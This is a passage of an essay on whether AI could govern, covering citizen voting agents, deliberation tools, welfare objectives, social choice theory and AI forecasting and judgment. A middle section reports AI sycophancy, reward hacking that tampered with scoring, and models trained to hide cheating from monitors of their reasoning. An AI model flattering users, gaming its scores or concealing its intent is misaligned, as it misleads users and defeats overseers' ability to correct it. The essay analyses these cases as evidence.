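Rozenshtein is less confident about his remedies than about his diagnosis. Congress could require its own approval before agencies deploy powerful systems, make emergencies expire after 30 or 60 days, and create an inspector general for AI. But presidents could veto these laws or interpret them narrowly, and the experiments on automation bias suggest that a required human reviewer might approve whatever the system recommends. He also wants Congress and the courts to have their own technical experts. Clark's tools for councillors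 apply the same idea to local government. If legislators, judges and opposition parties had advisers as good as the president's, the president would have less of an advantage, though they still couldn't examine information that the executive kept secret.

### A voting agent for every citizen

Hidalgo's proposal avoids this danger because it leaves no president to strengthen. In a 2018 TED talk, he called for a democracy with as many senators as citizens, in which each person would have an AI agent that knew their political preferences. Lechterman (2025), in *Could AI replace politicians?*, explains that the agents would negotiate with one another, settle disagreements and write legislation. Hidalgo sees politicians as middlemen, needed only because nobody has time to study every bill.

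He and two colleagues, Jairo Gudiño-Rosero and Umberto Grandi, tested part of the idea in 2024. They asked Brazilians to choose between policies from the programmes of the two main candidates in the 2022 presidential election, trained language models on some of the answers, and had the models predict the rest. The predictions were more accurate than assuming that everyone supports whatever their preferred candidate proposes. An early version of the paper reported accuracies of 69 to 76 percent, with better results for liberal and college-educated participants. An agent with that record would misvote on 24 to 31 percent of the questions, and would make more errors for some groups than for others. But the models had only a short list of demographic facts and preferences for each person, and an agent that had talked with its owner for years might do much better.

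Lechterman objects that the experts who design the agents would become kingmakers. The public would have to authorise them somehow, probably by voting, and would then be choosing representatives again. In his talk, Hidalgo proposed an open marketplace where citizens could choose among competing algorithms or write their own. That would help against a biased agent, but somebody would still have to write the rules by which the agents negotiate, and those rules would apply to everyone.

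*One Person, One Bot* (Lavi, 2025) proposes a "democratic swarm" in which people's AI agents vote on every bill. Owners could decide how much freedom to give their agents and step in on any question they cared about. Liat Lavi, who teaches at the Bezalel Academy of Arts and Design in Israel, compares the agent to a lawyer, who works for a client but knows more about the subject. She sets aside errors and bias, assuming engineers will fix them, and asks what would still be wrong if they did.

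One remaining problem is populism. Voters who bear no responsibility for the results may be careless, and someone could manipulate millions of agents at once by planting false information in what the agents read. Lavi would protect basic principles with separate, more demanding procedures, as constitutions do now, and might let citizens choose their agents' sources. Privacy is another problem, since each agent would hold a detailed record of its owner's politics. Lavi replies that armies and banks manage to protect their secrets, and that people care less about political privacy than they used to. She adds that they would need it less once power was widely distributed. This seems too hopeful, because people also hide their votes from employers and relatives.

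Lavi thinks the most serious weakness is that only a strong central authority could set up the swarm, and it would then have to give its power away. People who work hard to gain power rarely do that. She admits that this makes the model almost paradoxical, and her only reply is a version of Pascal's wager, that the system has a small chance of being used if somebody develops it and no chance if nobody does.

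Both proposals also replace the legislature more than they replace a president. Agents could vote on a budget, but a prime minister also has to persuade a reluctant minister to take a job, or decide at night whether to believe an intelligence report. Software could poll fifty million agents in seconds, but a government couldn't share a secret with all of them and keep it. The swarm would therefore need someone to run the executive, and if people gave that job to a machine, it would be an AI president.

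### Drafting common ground

The Habermas Machine is less ambitious and has much better evidence behind it. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind built it and published the results in *Science* in 2024. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who argued that legitimate decisions come from free and reasoned discussion. The system helps small groups of people find a statement they can all support, in four steps:

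1. Each person privately writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts several possible group statements from these opinions. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and the system holds a simulated election to pick one.
3. The participants read the winning draft and write criticisms of it.
4. The system uses the criticisms to produce revised statements, and the participants choose among them.

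The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. Participants preferred the machine's statements 56 percent of the time over those a human mediator had written from the same opinions, and rated the machine's as clearer and less biased. Agreement within the groups rose by about eight percentage points. The machine's statements followed the majority but also included the minority's objections. The findings held up in an online citizens' assembly chosen to represent the British population.

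The human mediators were ordinary participants, so the experiment doesn't show that the machine would beat a professional mediator. The system also doesn't check facts, and a group can agree on something false or too vague to act on. Lavi complains that tools like this still need people to read and write, which limits how many can take part. Anyone who shares Mill's fear of a passive public would consider the reading and writing an advantage over Lavi's swarm, because participants have to think about the question themselves.

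Lechterman prefers such tools to any plan for replacing politicians. But the Habermas Machine's main weakness as an alternative to leaders is that it only produces statements. In the experiments, nobody had to carry one out, pay for it or defend it when it went wrong. A government could use the system to find a compromise on pensions that the public would accept, but a minister would still have to put it into law and deal with the people who lost out.

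## Can an AI be trained to maximise a nation's happiness?

Developers who put a machine in executive office would have to give it an objective, whereas a minister can carry out a compromise on pensions with only a rough sense of its purpose. Joshua Davis, in arguing for an AI president, stated that objective in two ways. In one, the AI aims for the happiness of the most people without infringing civil liberties. In the other, it tries to satisfy a majority of voters within the law. These objectives can call for opposite policies, although they sound similar.

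### Three rules and five citizens

Suppose that someone can measure happiness and that citizens vote for whatever would make them happiest. Let hᵢ(x) be the happiness of citizen i under policy x. Davis's two objectives then become the first two rules below. The third, a common rival to both, is usually associated with the American philosopher John Rawls, though he applied his version to things like income rather than happiness.

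- The total rule: among policies that infringe nobody's civil liberties, choose the x with the largest Σ hᵢ(x).
- The majority rule: among lawful policies, choose the x that wins a vote against every other lawful policy y, so that more citizens have hᵢ(x) > hᵢ(y) than have hᵢ(y) > hᵢ(x).
- The worst-off rule: among policies that infringe nobody's civil liberties, choose the x with the largest min hᵢ(x), the score of whoever is least happy.

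Suppose a country has five citizens, who all score 5 out of 10 today. Its government can choose from three policies, none of which breaks a law or infringes a right.

| Policy | Citizens' scores | Total | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 25 | 5 |
| A | 9, 9, 9, 2, 2 | 31 | 2 |
| B | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 30 | 6 |
| C | 4, 4, 4, 10, 10 | 32 | 4 |

C is the best option under the total rule, although it leaves three of the five worse off than they are now. A is the best under the majority rule, since it beats B, C and no change by three votes to two each. B is the best under the worst-off rule. A more intelligent machine would get the same three answers, because the rules have different goals and do not differ on the facts.

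Davis's phrase "the most people" is also ambiguous and might mean the largest number of happy people instead of the largest sum. B is better if we count everyone who becomes happier than today (five people), but A is better if we count everyone who reaches at least 7 (three people). Developers would have to choose one meaning before training began.

The constraints rule out some policies before the comparison starts. If A worked by taking the last two citizens' homes without compensation, a right to property would exclude it. But nearly every policy affects somebody's liberty. A quarantine restricts movement, and any increase in policing brings some risk of wrongful arrest. A machine barred from taking any such risk could do almost nothing. If it were allowed to take small risks, it would still have to weigh rights against happiness to decide which were small enough. Requiring it to act within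 the law is an even weaker limit, because a legislature can change the law to suit the majority.

Researchers who train AI systems to set taxes in simulated economies already have to write formulas of this kind. In *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025), a small language model set income tax for a hundred simulated workers. Its objective was Σ uᵢ/zᵢ, where u is a worker's wellbeing and z is their income before tax. A gain in wellbeing for someone on $20,000 therefore counts ten times as much as the same gain for someone on $200,000. When the workers had time to adjust to each tax change, the model reached about 90 percent of the best possible score. Letting the workers vote every year on whether to replace the model raised welfare further.

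An earlier system, the AI Economist, maximised productivity multiplied by equality. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, reports that it recommended taxing each extra dollar at more than 50 percent at every level of income, and at up to 80 percent for lower earners, which few governments would consider. *TaxAgent* (2025) describes another language-model planner, which beat the standard economic formula for optimal taxes by increasing equality with little loss of productivity. These systems optimise a formula well, at least in simulation, but the researchers decided how much each simulated person's welfare would count.

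### Adding up happiness

The total rule treats a point of one citizen's happiness as equal to a point of anyone else's. In the second part of his interview with Claude, Koenfucius suggests that a superintelligence might manage a sum that is beyond human minds. Claude replies that more computing power can't supply the common unit the sum needs, because two people who each rate their lives at seven may not mean the same thing.

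In the example, C's total is one point higher than A's. If a point on the last two citizens' scale is worth just 7 percent less than a point on the others', A has the higher total. A survey probably could not detect so small a difference.

The British economist Lionel Robbins argued in 1932 that comparing one person's happiness with another's has no scientific basis, because nobody can look into another person's mind. But people make such comparisons all the time. A nurse treats a broken leg before a headache, and few would call that arbitrary. Over a whole country, many of the errors in happiness scores may also cancel out, provided that people who score themselves generously or harshly are spread evenly among a policy's winners and losers. They won't if one generation or region habitually gives lower scores and the policy moves money towards or away from it. Brain scans might eventually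 help, but somebody would still have to decide which brain states count as equally happy.

The majority rule avoids the problem because applying it requires knowing only which policy each citizen prefers. The worst-off rule requires knowing who is worse off than whom, but not by how much.

### What Arrow's theorem excludes

An AI could therefore give up on measuring happiness and work from people's rankings of the options. Kenneth Arrow, an American economist, proved in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951) that every method of doing this has a serious flaw. Suppose there are at least two voters and three options, and the method has to turn any possible set of individual rankings into a single consistent ranking for the group. Arrow added three conditions:

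1. If everyone prefers X to Y, the group ranks X above Y.
2. The group's ranking of X against Y depends only on how individuals rank those two, whatever they think of Z.
3. There is no dictator, meaning a person whose preferences always become the group's.

No method can satisfy all of this. Majority voting fails because it can produce a cycle. If one voter ranks the options X, Y, Z, another Y, Z, X, and a third Z, X, Y, then X beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X, each by two votes to one. Even a superintelligence could not find a method that meets every requirement, just as it could not find the largest prime number, because neither exists.

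Majority preferences can still be consistent under the theorem, as they are in the five-citizen example. They are also consistent when opinions vary along a single line, as when each of an odd number of voters has a favourite tax rate and likes other rates less the further they are from it. The theorem also applies only to methods that use rankings alone. As Claude points out in the interview, Arrow assumed that nobody knows how much people care. The theorem doesn't apply to the total rule, which uses that information, but to get it someone would have to find the common unit of happiness that Robbins thought impossible. An AI ruler would therefore face either the limits Arrow proved or the problem of finding that unit.

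People can also misreport what they want. Tacchetti and colleagues note that strategic voting is unavoidable in ranked systems unless they have another serious defect, such as a dictator. Scores are at least as easy to manipulate. If the five citizens know that the AI will add up their answers, the first three can claim that C would leave them at 0 instead of 4. The total for C then falls from 32 to 20, and A wins. An AI that inferred happiness from behaviour would be harder to fool, though people who knew which behaviour it tracked could change that too.

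### People who don't exist yet

A president's decisions on climate, debt and housing affect people who are not yet born, and help determine who will be born. Future people can't vote, so the majority rule leaves them out unless living voters care about them. The total rule can include them, but then the government can raise the total by increasing the population. Five citizens with a happiness of 6 each make a total of 30, while thirty-one people with a happiness of 1 each, whose lives are barely worth living, make 31. The British philosopher Derek Parfit called the general form of this result the "repugnant conclusion" in *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

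Maximising the average instead avoids that conclusion, but it favours getting rid of unhappy people. Policy A gives an average of 6.2, which would rise to 9 if the two unhappy citizens disappeared. Civil liberties would prevent the AI from killing them, but perhaps not from making the country so unpleasant for them that they emigrated.

Governments often give benefits less weight the later they arrive. At a discount of 3 percent a year, a point of happiness a century from now counts for about a twentieth as much as a point today. Data on interest rates and growth can inform the discount for money, but the discount for happiness depends on what the living owe to later generations, which no measurement can settle.

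### How governments measure happiness now

Governments mostly measure happiness by asking people about it. Since 2011 Britain's Office for National Statistics has asked a large sample of people how satisfied they are with their lives nowadays, on a scale from 0 to 10. Economists convert the answers into wellbeing-adjusted life years, or WELLBYs. One WELLBY is a change of one point in one person's life satisfaction for one year. In 2021 British Treasury guidance valued a WELLBY at £13,000, within a range of £10,000 to £16,000, so that officials could compare, say, a mental health programme with a new road.

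By this measure, policy A produces 6 WELLBYs a year, B produces 5 and C produces 7. The method applies the total rule and puts a monetary value on each WELLBY. It assumes that a point of life satisfaction is worth the same whoever gains it.

Life satisfaction isn't quite the same as happiness. Parents of small children may be tired and anxious most days and still be very satisfied with their lives. People also adapt to good and bad fortune, so an AI that followed the survey might undervalue clean water because people are used to having it, or neglect a group that has got used to bad treatment.

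Officials can manage these faults as long as the survey is one piece of evidence among many. They know roughly where it is misleading, and few of them have much power to change the national average. An AI trained to raise that average would be in a very different position.

### When the measure becomes the target

A fourth policy, D, changes nothing in anyone's life but persuades all five citizens to report 7 when they are still at 5. The reported total is 35, more than under A, B or C, and D appears to produce 10 WELLBYs a year. D would also win under the worst-off rule if that rule used reported scores, because nobody reports less than 7. A would still win under the majority rule, because three citizens report 9 under A, but it would lose to a campaign that got everyone to report 10.

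Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. In 2006, Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood gave an example from the English health service. Hospitals had to deal with emergency patients within four hours of arrival, and some kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until they were confident of meeting the target.

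Part of the problem is statistical, because a policy's measured score, s, is the sum of its true effect, h, and the measurement error, e. An AI that picks the policy with the highest s will tend to pick one with a high h but also a high e. If h and e vary independently along bell curves of equal width, then on average half of the winning policy's apparent advantage is error. In that case the chosen policy is still better, on average, than a typical one.

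The damage is much worse when a policy can change the measurement directly, as D does. Ministries rarely devise such policies because they lack the means or the imagination. An AI that searches millions of options is more likely to find one, and the score gives it no reason to prefer a real improvement.

Developers have found that rewarding an AI system for users' approval can teach it to flatter them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to the model behind ChatGPT within days of releasing it, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward that had kept flattery in check. Users who tried the update before its release had seemed to like it. Rewarding an AI president for citizens' approval would likewise encourage it to flatter them.

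In June 2025, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported a closer parallel to D. It asked OpenAI's o3 model to write a faster program. Instead, the model found the answer that the scoring software had already computed, returned it, and interfered with the timing. Researchers call such shortcuts reward hacks.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so developers can often see when a model plans to cheat. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tried penalising a model for writing such plans. After enough of this training, the model kept cheating but stopped writing the plans down.

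Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a case where developers did something similar by accident. In a small training run that was not part of any production model, a penalty for shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning. According to figures quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent during training, which on its own would look like success. But features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26 percent more frequent, and the share of hacks the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer affected the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the start.

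The features that Google counted are only indirect signs of hacking, and the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its hacks at the end. But the penalty made the model's reasoning look better without making its work more honest. This can happen even if a machine isn't trying to deceive or sabotage anyone. A government that penalised its AI for every admitted failure could likewise teach it to admit fewer failures.

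Developers can limit the damage by stopping training early, combining several measures, or keeping some measures out of the training to use as a check. For example, a government might train its AI on the life-satisfaction survey and compare the results with hospital admissions and suicide rates, which the AI was not rewarded for changing. But stopping early limits how hard the AI pursues its objective, which also reduces the benefit of having a machine maximise happiness. The separate checks stop working if people use them to correct the AI so often that they become targets too.

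### An AI that learned to win votes

*Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known attempt to train an AI on something like Davis's majority objective. Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained a system to share out money in a way that people would vote for.

The researchers used a four-player game. In each round, players receive coins and decide how many to keep and how many to put into a common fund, which grows by 60 percent. A referee then divides the fund. One player receives 10 coins a round, and the other three all receive the same number, between 2 and 10. If the referee divides the fund equally, a player gets back only 0.4 of a coin for each coin contributed, so a player ends up with the most coins by contributing nothing and taking a share of what the others contribute.

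The researchers compared the AI with three traditional ways of dividing the fund. Suppose that the rich player contributes 5 of 10 coins and the others contribute both of their 2. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6, and the three methods divide it like this:

| Method | Rich player gets | Each other player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian: equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian: in proportion to coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
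| Liberal egalitarian: in proportion to the fraction of one's own coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

The researchers trained the AI in a simulation. They recorded people playing the game and trained neural networks to imitate them. They had found that people's votes depended mainly on their payouts relative to the coins they had started with, so the simulated players voted on that basis. The AI then practised on the simulated players, adjusting its method of division to win as many of their votes as possible. Finally, new groups of people played ten rounds under the AI and ten under a rival method, then voted on which to use for a last set of rounds with real money at stake.

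In the main experiment, with 2,508 people, the AI won 66.2 percent of votes against the strict egalitarian method, 60.8 percent against the libertarian one and 54.5 percent against the liberal egalitarian one. Where inequality was greatest, it did no better than the liberal egalitarian method, winning 47.4 percent of votes. The researchers also trained 61 people as referees for about an hour and paid them £2 for every vote they won. Of the 244 players who tried both the AI and a human referee, 62.4 percent preferred the AI.

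The AI's method resembled the liberal egalitarian one, but it returned almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half their coins. The method was fairly easy to understand because the researchers had deliberately given the AI no memory of earlier rounds.

So an AI can be trained on votes to produce a policy that real people prefer, even over the policies of other people competing for the same votes. But this AI could only divide coins. It couldn't talk to the players or change how they judged their payouts, so it couldn't have adopted anything like policy D. An AI president could try to change people's judgements through speeches, statistics and schools.

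Another part of the experiment shows that the minority, the rich player, was protected because the majority needed that player's coins. The researchers trained a second AI on simulated players who cared only about their own payouts. It paid mainly the other three players, who had most of the votes. The rich player soon stopped contributing, which left everyone poorer, and 57.2 percent of 736 people preferred the original AI. People who are too ill to work have nothing comparable to withhold. Koster and colleagues acknowledge the danger of a "tyranny of the majority" and suggest building protections for minorities into the objective. They also deny that their results support "AI government", and would leave policy decisions to elected humans.

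*Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024) describes a later experiment that replaced votes with the total rule. Groups of four drew money from a shared pool for up to 40 rounds, and the pool grew only if they put enough back. Some of the 640 participants played under an AI that aimed to maximise the players' combined earnings.

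Equal shares encouraged people to give nothing back, and only 5 percent of those games reached the last round with all four players still receiving money. When allocations depended on what each player had returned in the previous round, 60 percent of games reached the last round, but never with all four players still receiving money. The AI's groups took home about 150 percent more than these groups and shared it more equally. Their Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 for perfect equality to 1, was just over 0.2, compared with just under 0.4. The AI achieved this by adjusting how much it gave to the size of the pool and by briefly cutting off players who gave nothing back.

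Nobody had trained the AI to value equality, but including everyone raised the total in this game because players whom the AI shut out could not add to the pool. In the five-citizen example, the total rule favoured the unequal policy C because equality did not raise the total there. Whether a real policy is more like the game or the example is a factual question that an AI might be good at answering. The researchers also derived a simpler method from the AI's behaviour, which performed about as well and was more popular with players. A government could adopt such a method through ordinary legislation, without putting an AI in office.

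Other successors have needed less human input or been applied to harder games. Tacchetti and colleagues describe one that started with a random method of division and, after about seven cycles of voting and retraining, produced a method more popular than strong human designs. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) studies the problem in a network of many small, overlapping pools, where a planner can decide only how to divide what each pool produces.

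The review also raises a difficulty that the friar Dominique Dubarle would have recognised in 1948. The simulated citizens imitate people who lived under the old rules, but new rules change how people behave. Researchers therefore need good models of people to design a policy, but can't build those models until the policy is in force. Citizens who know that their behaviour will train the planner can also act differently to get the policy they want. Researchers can keep collecting data and starting again in a laboratory, but an AI president would have to do this with a whole country.

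### Principles instead of a maximum

Even a perfect measure of happiness wouldn't settle whether anyone should maximise it. Robert Nozick, an American philosopher, imagined in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) a machine that could give people any experiences they liked. He thought most people would refuse to plug in, because they want to do things and not just feel as if they had. The total rule would mean connecting all five citizens at 10 each, for a total of 50, unless the constraint on civil liberties required their consent. When Koenfucius proposes such machines, Claude answers that they would work only on people who didn't know they were inside one, and that deceiving them is a red line.

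The philosopher Karl Popper recommended minimising suffering instead of maximising happiness, because people agree more about what hurts than about what pleases. But R. N. Smart pointed out in 1958 that a ruler who cared only about suffering would have reason to kill everyone painlessly.

The best reply to all these problems is that an AI ruler could follow written principles, as officials do, and needn't maximise anything. A law on disability benefits, for example, gives a welfare office duties and limits without telling it to maximise claimants' happiness. Anthropic already trains Claude on a written constitution, which relies more on judgment than on rules but includes a short list of absolute prohibitions.

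In the interview, Claude sketches what such principles might be for a government. The AI would work to reduce suffering that nobody chose, such as disease, poverty and violence, and would keep everyone above a floor. Above that floor, it would protect people's freedom to choose difficult things, like a risky climb or a business that will probably fail, and would not push them towards comfort. It would never deceive people or secretly steer their choices. A chatbot's answers to a blogger are weak evidence of how it would govern, but the proposal has advantages. An AI that only has to keep people above a floor has less reason to search for extreme policies once everyone is above it. Citizens could also read the principles, argue about them and have a legislature amend them, which would be much harder with a reward model made of billions of numbers.

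Developers would still have to train the AI to follow the principles by scoring its answers, and that score is another proxy. The AI would also have to interpret the principles, as the Machines do in Asimov's story when they extend a rule against harming a human to cover humanity as a whole. And principles conflict when money is short. If the AI would spend £50,000 but not £5 million to lift one person above the floor, it has put a rough price on doing so, even though no formula contains one. It could avoid setting a price by giving the floor absolute priority, but then the entire budget might go to the last few people below it.

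Principles also leave many choices open. In the five-citizen country, a floor of 5 rules out A and C, and the ban on deception rules out D. That leaves B, which makes everyone happier than today. But if there were also a policy E, which gave 8, 8, 8, 5, 5, the principles would permit both B and E. E has the higher total, 34 against 30, and would win a vote by three to two, but B is better for the two citizens who would gain nothing from E. The AI would need a further rule to choose between B and E, or would have to ask the voters.

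## Would an AI judge better than politicians?

After someone has set an AI president's goals, it still has to work out which decisions would achieve them. Davis's argument depends on the AI doing this better than politicians. In deciding whether to invade Iraq in 2003, George W. Bush had to forecast what would happen with and without a war, and weigh reports that might be wrong. He also had to decide how many lives removing a dictator was worth, and deal with a regime that had a long record of deceiving inspectors. A leader or an AI system can be good at some of these tasks and poor at others.

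### Forecasting

The American psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known study of how well people forecast politics. From the mid-1980s he asked 284 professional commentators and advisers on politics and economics to put probabilities on future events. By 2003 he had 82,361 forecasts, which he analysed in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Most questions had three possible answers, such as whether a country's defence spending would rise, fall or stay about the same. The experts did worse than simple statistical rules, and worse than someone who gave every answer a one-in-three chance. Specialists on a country were barely better at forecasting its future than well-read amateurs. When the experts forecast about five years ahead, their accuracy was close to chance.

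Few of these experts held elected office, so the study doesn't directly measure politicians, but politicians get much of their advice from such people. Some humans do much better. In a tournament that the US intelligence agencies funded from 2011, Tetlock and his colleagues found that the top 2 percent of their volunteers, whom they called superforecasters, stayed well ahead of the rest from year to year.

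AI systems now compete with forecasters of about that standard. Metaculus, a forecasting website, sets a team of ten professionals against a team of the ten best AI "bots", programs that research a question and give a probability without human help. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' average score per question, where zero would be a tie:

| Season | Bot team's score | Statistically clear human win? |
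|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

Metaculus bases its scores on the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened. On yes-or-no questions, a score of −20 means roughly that the bots gave the right answer a 57 percent chance when the humans gave it 70 percent. A score of −0.26 means a difference of less than a quarter of a percentage point, far too small to tell from luck. Individual humans still had an edge, since four of the ten professionals beat every bot. The choice of bots for the team also mattered, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

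Other results are similar. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute announced in July that AI agents had probably matched skilled humans on its test, ForecastBench. In August, bots held five of the top ten places, including first, in a Metaculus competition that was still running. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but a year earlier he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best humans. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes a founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. Alexander believes him, but they met at a prediction market conference, which founders whose bots lost money had less reason to attend.

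De Neufville still thinks AI systems have worse judgment than people, meaning a weaker feel for how things usually go. But he now thinks this matters less than he used to believe, because human forecasters often use judgment in place of analysis they don't have time to do. For one question, his company's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. A minister couldn't do that for every decision, and neither could most ministries.

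An AI president would probably forecast better than most politicians, at least on the sort of question that forecasting tournaments ask. Those questions usually have an answer within months, while a pension reform takes decades to play out. They also mostly ask what will happen, while a president needs to know what would happen under each of several choices. The answers can be very different. For example, a good forecaster should give a high probability that a banking crisis will follow if the president orders emergency lending, because presidents order it when banks are already failing. But the president needs to know whether the order would make a crisis less likely. Tournaments can rarely score a forecast of that effect, because the president either gives the order or doesn't, and nobody sees what would have happened otherwise.

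### Weighing evidence

In "Nonrepresentative Representatives" (2018), Lior Sheffer and colleagues found that serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel were at least as prone to standard reasoning errors as ordinary citizens, and sometimes more so. Given the same decision problems, the politicians were more likely to keep funding a failing project because of what they had already spent on it, and more attached to whichever policy was presented as the status quo. Their willingness to take risks also depended heavily on how the outcomes were worded. In the classic version of that test, people choose differently when the same programme is described as saving 200 of 600 people than when it is described as letting 400 die.

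Giving politicians more information may not help. Martin Baekgaard and colleagues (2019) asked 954 Danish politicians to read simple figures on the performance of public and private providers. Many misread figures that conflicted with their views on privatisation, and those who received more evidence relied more on their prior views. These findings support the part of Davis's premise that blames leaders' failures on ego, but cast some doubt on the part that blames a flood of information.

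Some popular evidence against human judgment is weaker. Advocates of AI in government often cite a 2011 study of Israeli parole boards, in which judges granted about 65 percent of requests just after a meal and almost none just before the next one. Critics soon pointed out that the order of cases wasn't random. Prisoners without lawyers, who usually lose, tended to come last in each session.

AI systems don't get hungry, but they too have faults when they weigh evidence. The research group Epoch AI tests them on its staff's own work, such as planning research, analysing data and designing charts. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Graders applied the standards for human employees, and a score of 100 percent meant that Epoch could hand over the task. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent.

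An AI can mistake a fault in its own method for a finding, which would be serious in a government. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and allowed them too little text to work with, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these blanks as an important discovery about what the models could do. A president who made the same mistake might cut a benefit because few people had claimed it, without noticing that the claim form didn't work.

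Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. In the research tasks, the models tended to keep their first attempt and had trouble picking out the findings that mattered. They also preferred their own output to better work by humans, which would be a problem for an AI president choosing between its own plan and a minister's. However, two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would, and Epoch had already dropped a basic chart-making task from the October round because AI could usually do it.

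*TASTE* tests judgment more directly, by asking which of two research proposals on AI safety is better. No later event shows which is better, so Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) use the opinions of experienced researchers as the answer. The researchers scored proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test keeps only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points and on which a researcher felt strongly confident. The best model in August, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60 percent of the 92 remaining pairs, compared with an estimated 77 percent for another human expert. Random guessing would do as well as the model about one time in 25, and Baig and colleagues tested many models, so even the best result is only weak evidence of skill. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the leaders on general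 tests of AI agents, scored near chance.

The human result is less impressive than it looks. Before discussion and filtering, two researchers agreed only about 53 percent of the time, barely better than chance. They knew their field, but on a typical pair of proposals they had hardly any shared judgment for a machine to match. Experts probably have little shared judgment on many political choices too.

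On another test, however, Claude Opus 5.5 beat human experts at designing experiments (*TasteVal*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra has since taken first place, according to *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz suspects that the test measures experimental design more than taste, and that some answers may have leaked to the models. He describes Astra as very intelligent but very unwise, good at extremely hard problems and bad at working out what the user wanted. It also seems to him very good at producing whatever an AI grader will like. If he is right, a system could be the best at designing experiments and still be poor at deciding which ones are worth doing. The second skill matters more for a president, who has officials to design things and spends much more of the day deciding what is worth doing.

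### Choosing among values

There is no measure of whether a leader has chosen the right values, so the evidence covers narrower questions, such as whether a leader knows what the public wants and applies principles consistently.

Politicians are surprisingly bad at judging public opinion. In "Inaccurate Politicians" (2023), Stefaan Walgrave and colleagues compared the guesses of politicians in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland with opinion surveys. The politicians made large errors, often got wrong which side had a majority, and did no better than ordinary citizens. They even misjudged their own party's voters. An AI president could easily do better, mainly by reading the surveys, but politicians could read them too.

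AI systems answer moral and political questions inconsistently, or did until recently. Vanessa Cheung and colleagues (2025) gave moral dilemmas to people and to four language models from 2024. The models preferred inaction more strongly than people did, and most of them leaned towards answering "no", so their advice could reverse when the researchers reworded the question. In 2024, Paul Röttger and colleagues found that models forced to pick an answer on a political questionnaire often took a different position when they could answer freely.

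Models also have political leanings. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall (2025) showed about 10,000 Americans the answers of 24 models to 30 political questions and asked which way each answer leaned. Both Republicans and Democrats thought nearly all the models leaned left on most questions. Instructing the models to be neutral reduced the perceived slant. The study measured how the answers looked, and an accurate answer may look slanted to someone who is wrong about the facts. But the result is hard to dismiss as partisan complaint, because Republicans and Democrats both saw a left slant.

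Companies have since worked on this. In November 2025 Anthropic tested several models on matched pairs of requests, such as one for an essay defending a Republican policy and one for an essay defending a Democratic policy, and counted how often both requests got equally good help. Its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 managed this in 94 percent of pairs, and two competitors scored slightly higher. Anthropic used a Claude model as the grader, which is a weakness. For an AI president, the larger difficulty is that a model scores well on this test by helping both sides equally, but a president has to choose between them, for example when deciding whether to sign or veto an abortion bill.

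A human president has leanings too, but voters usually know roughly what they are and may have chosen the president for them. Nobody votes for the leanings a model picks up in training. The AI in Davis's party-platform design is supposed to lean, but its built-in views would matter on any issue the platform didn't cover.

In Politico Magazine's *Could a Robot Be President?* (2017), Jonathan Zittrain, an internet law professor at Harvard, hoped that properly trained AI would help correct human bias by offering a way of "more systematically identifying bias in particular and unfairness in general". Engineers can give a model the same case ten thousand times and change only the applicant's race or party, which nobody can do with a minister. This makes a model's biases easier to find than a minister's, which would be an advantage for an AI in office, provided that outsiders were allowed to run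 the tests.

### Deception and crises

In *Could robots do better than our current leaders?*, Zeger van der Wal, a public policy professor in Singapore, argued in 2018 that machines would be least useful where information is contested, morally ambiguous or partly hidden. He pointed out that governments make major policy and conduct diplomacy under these conditions.

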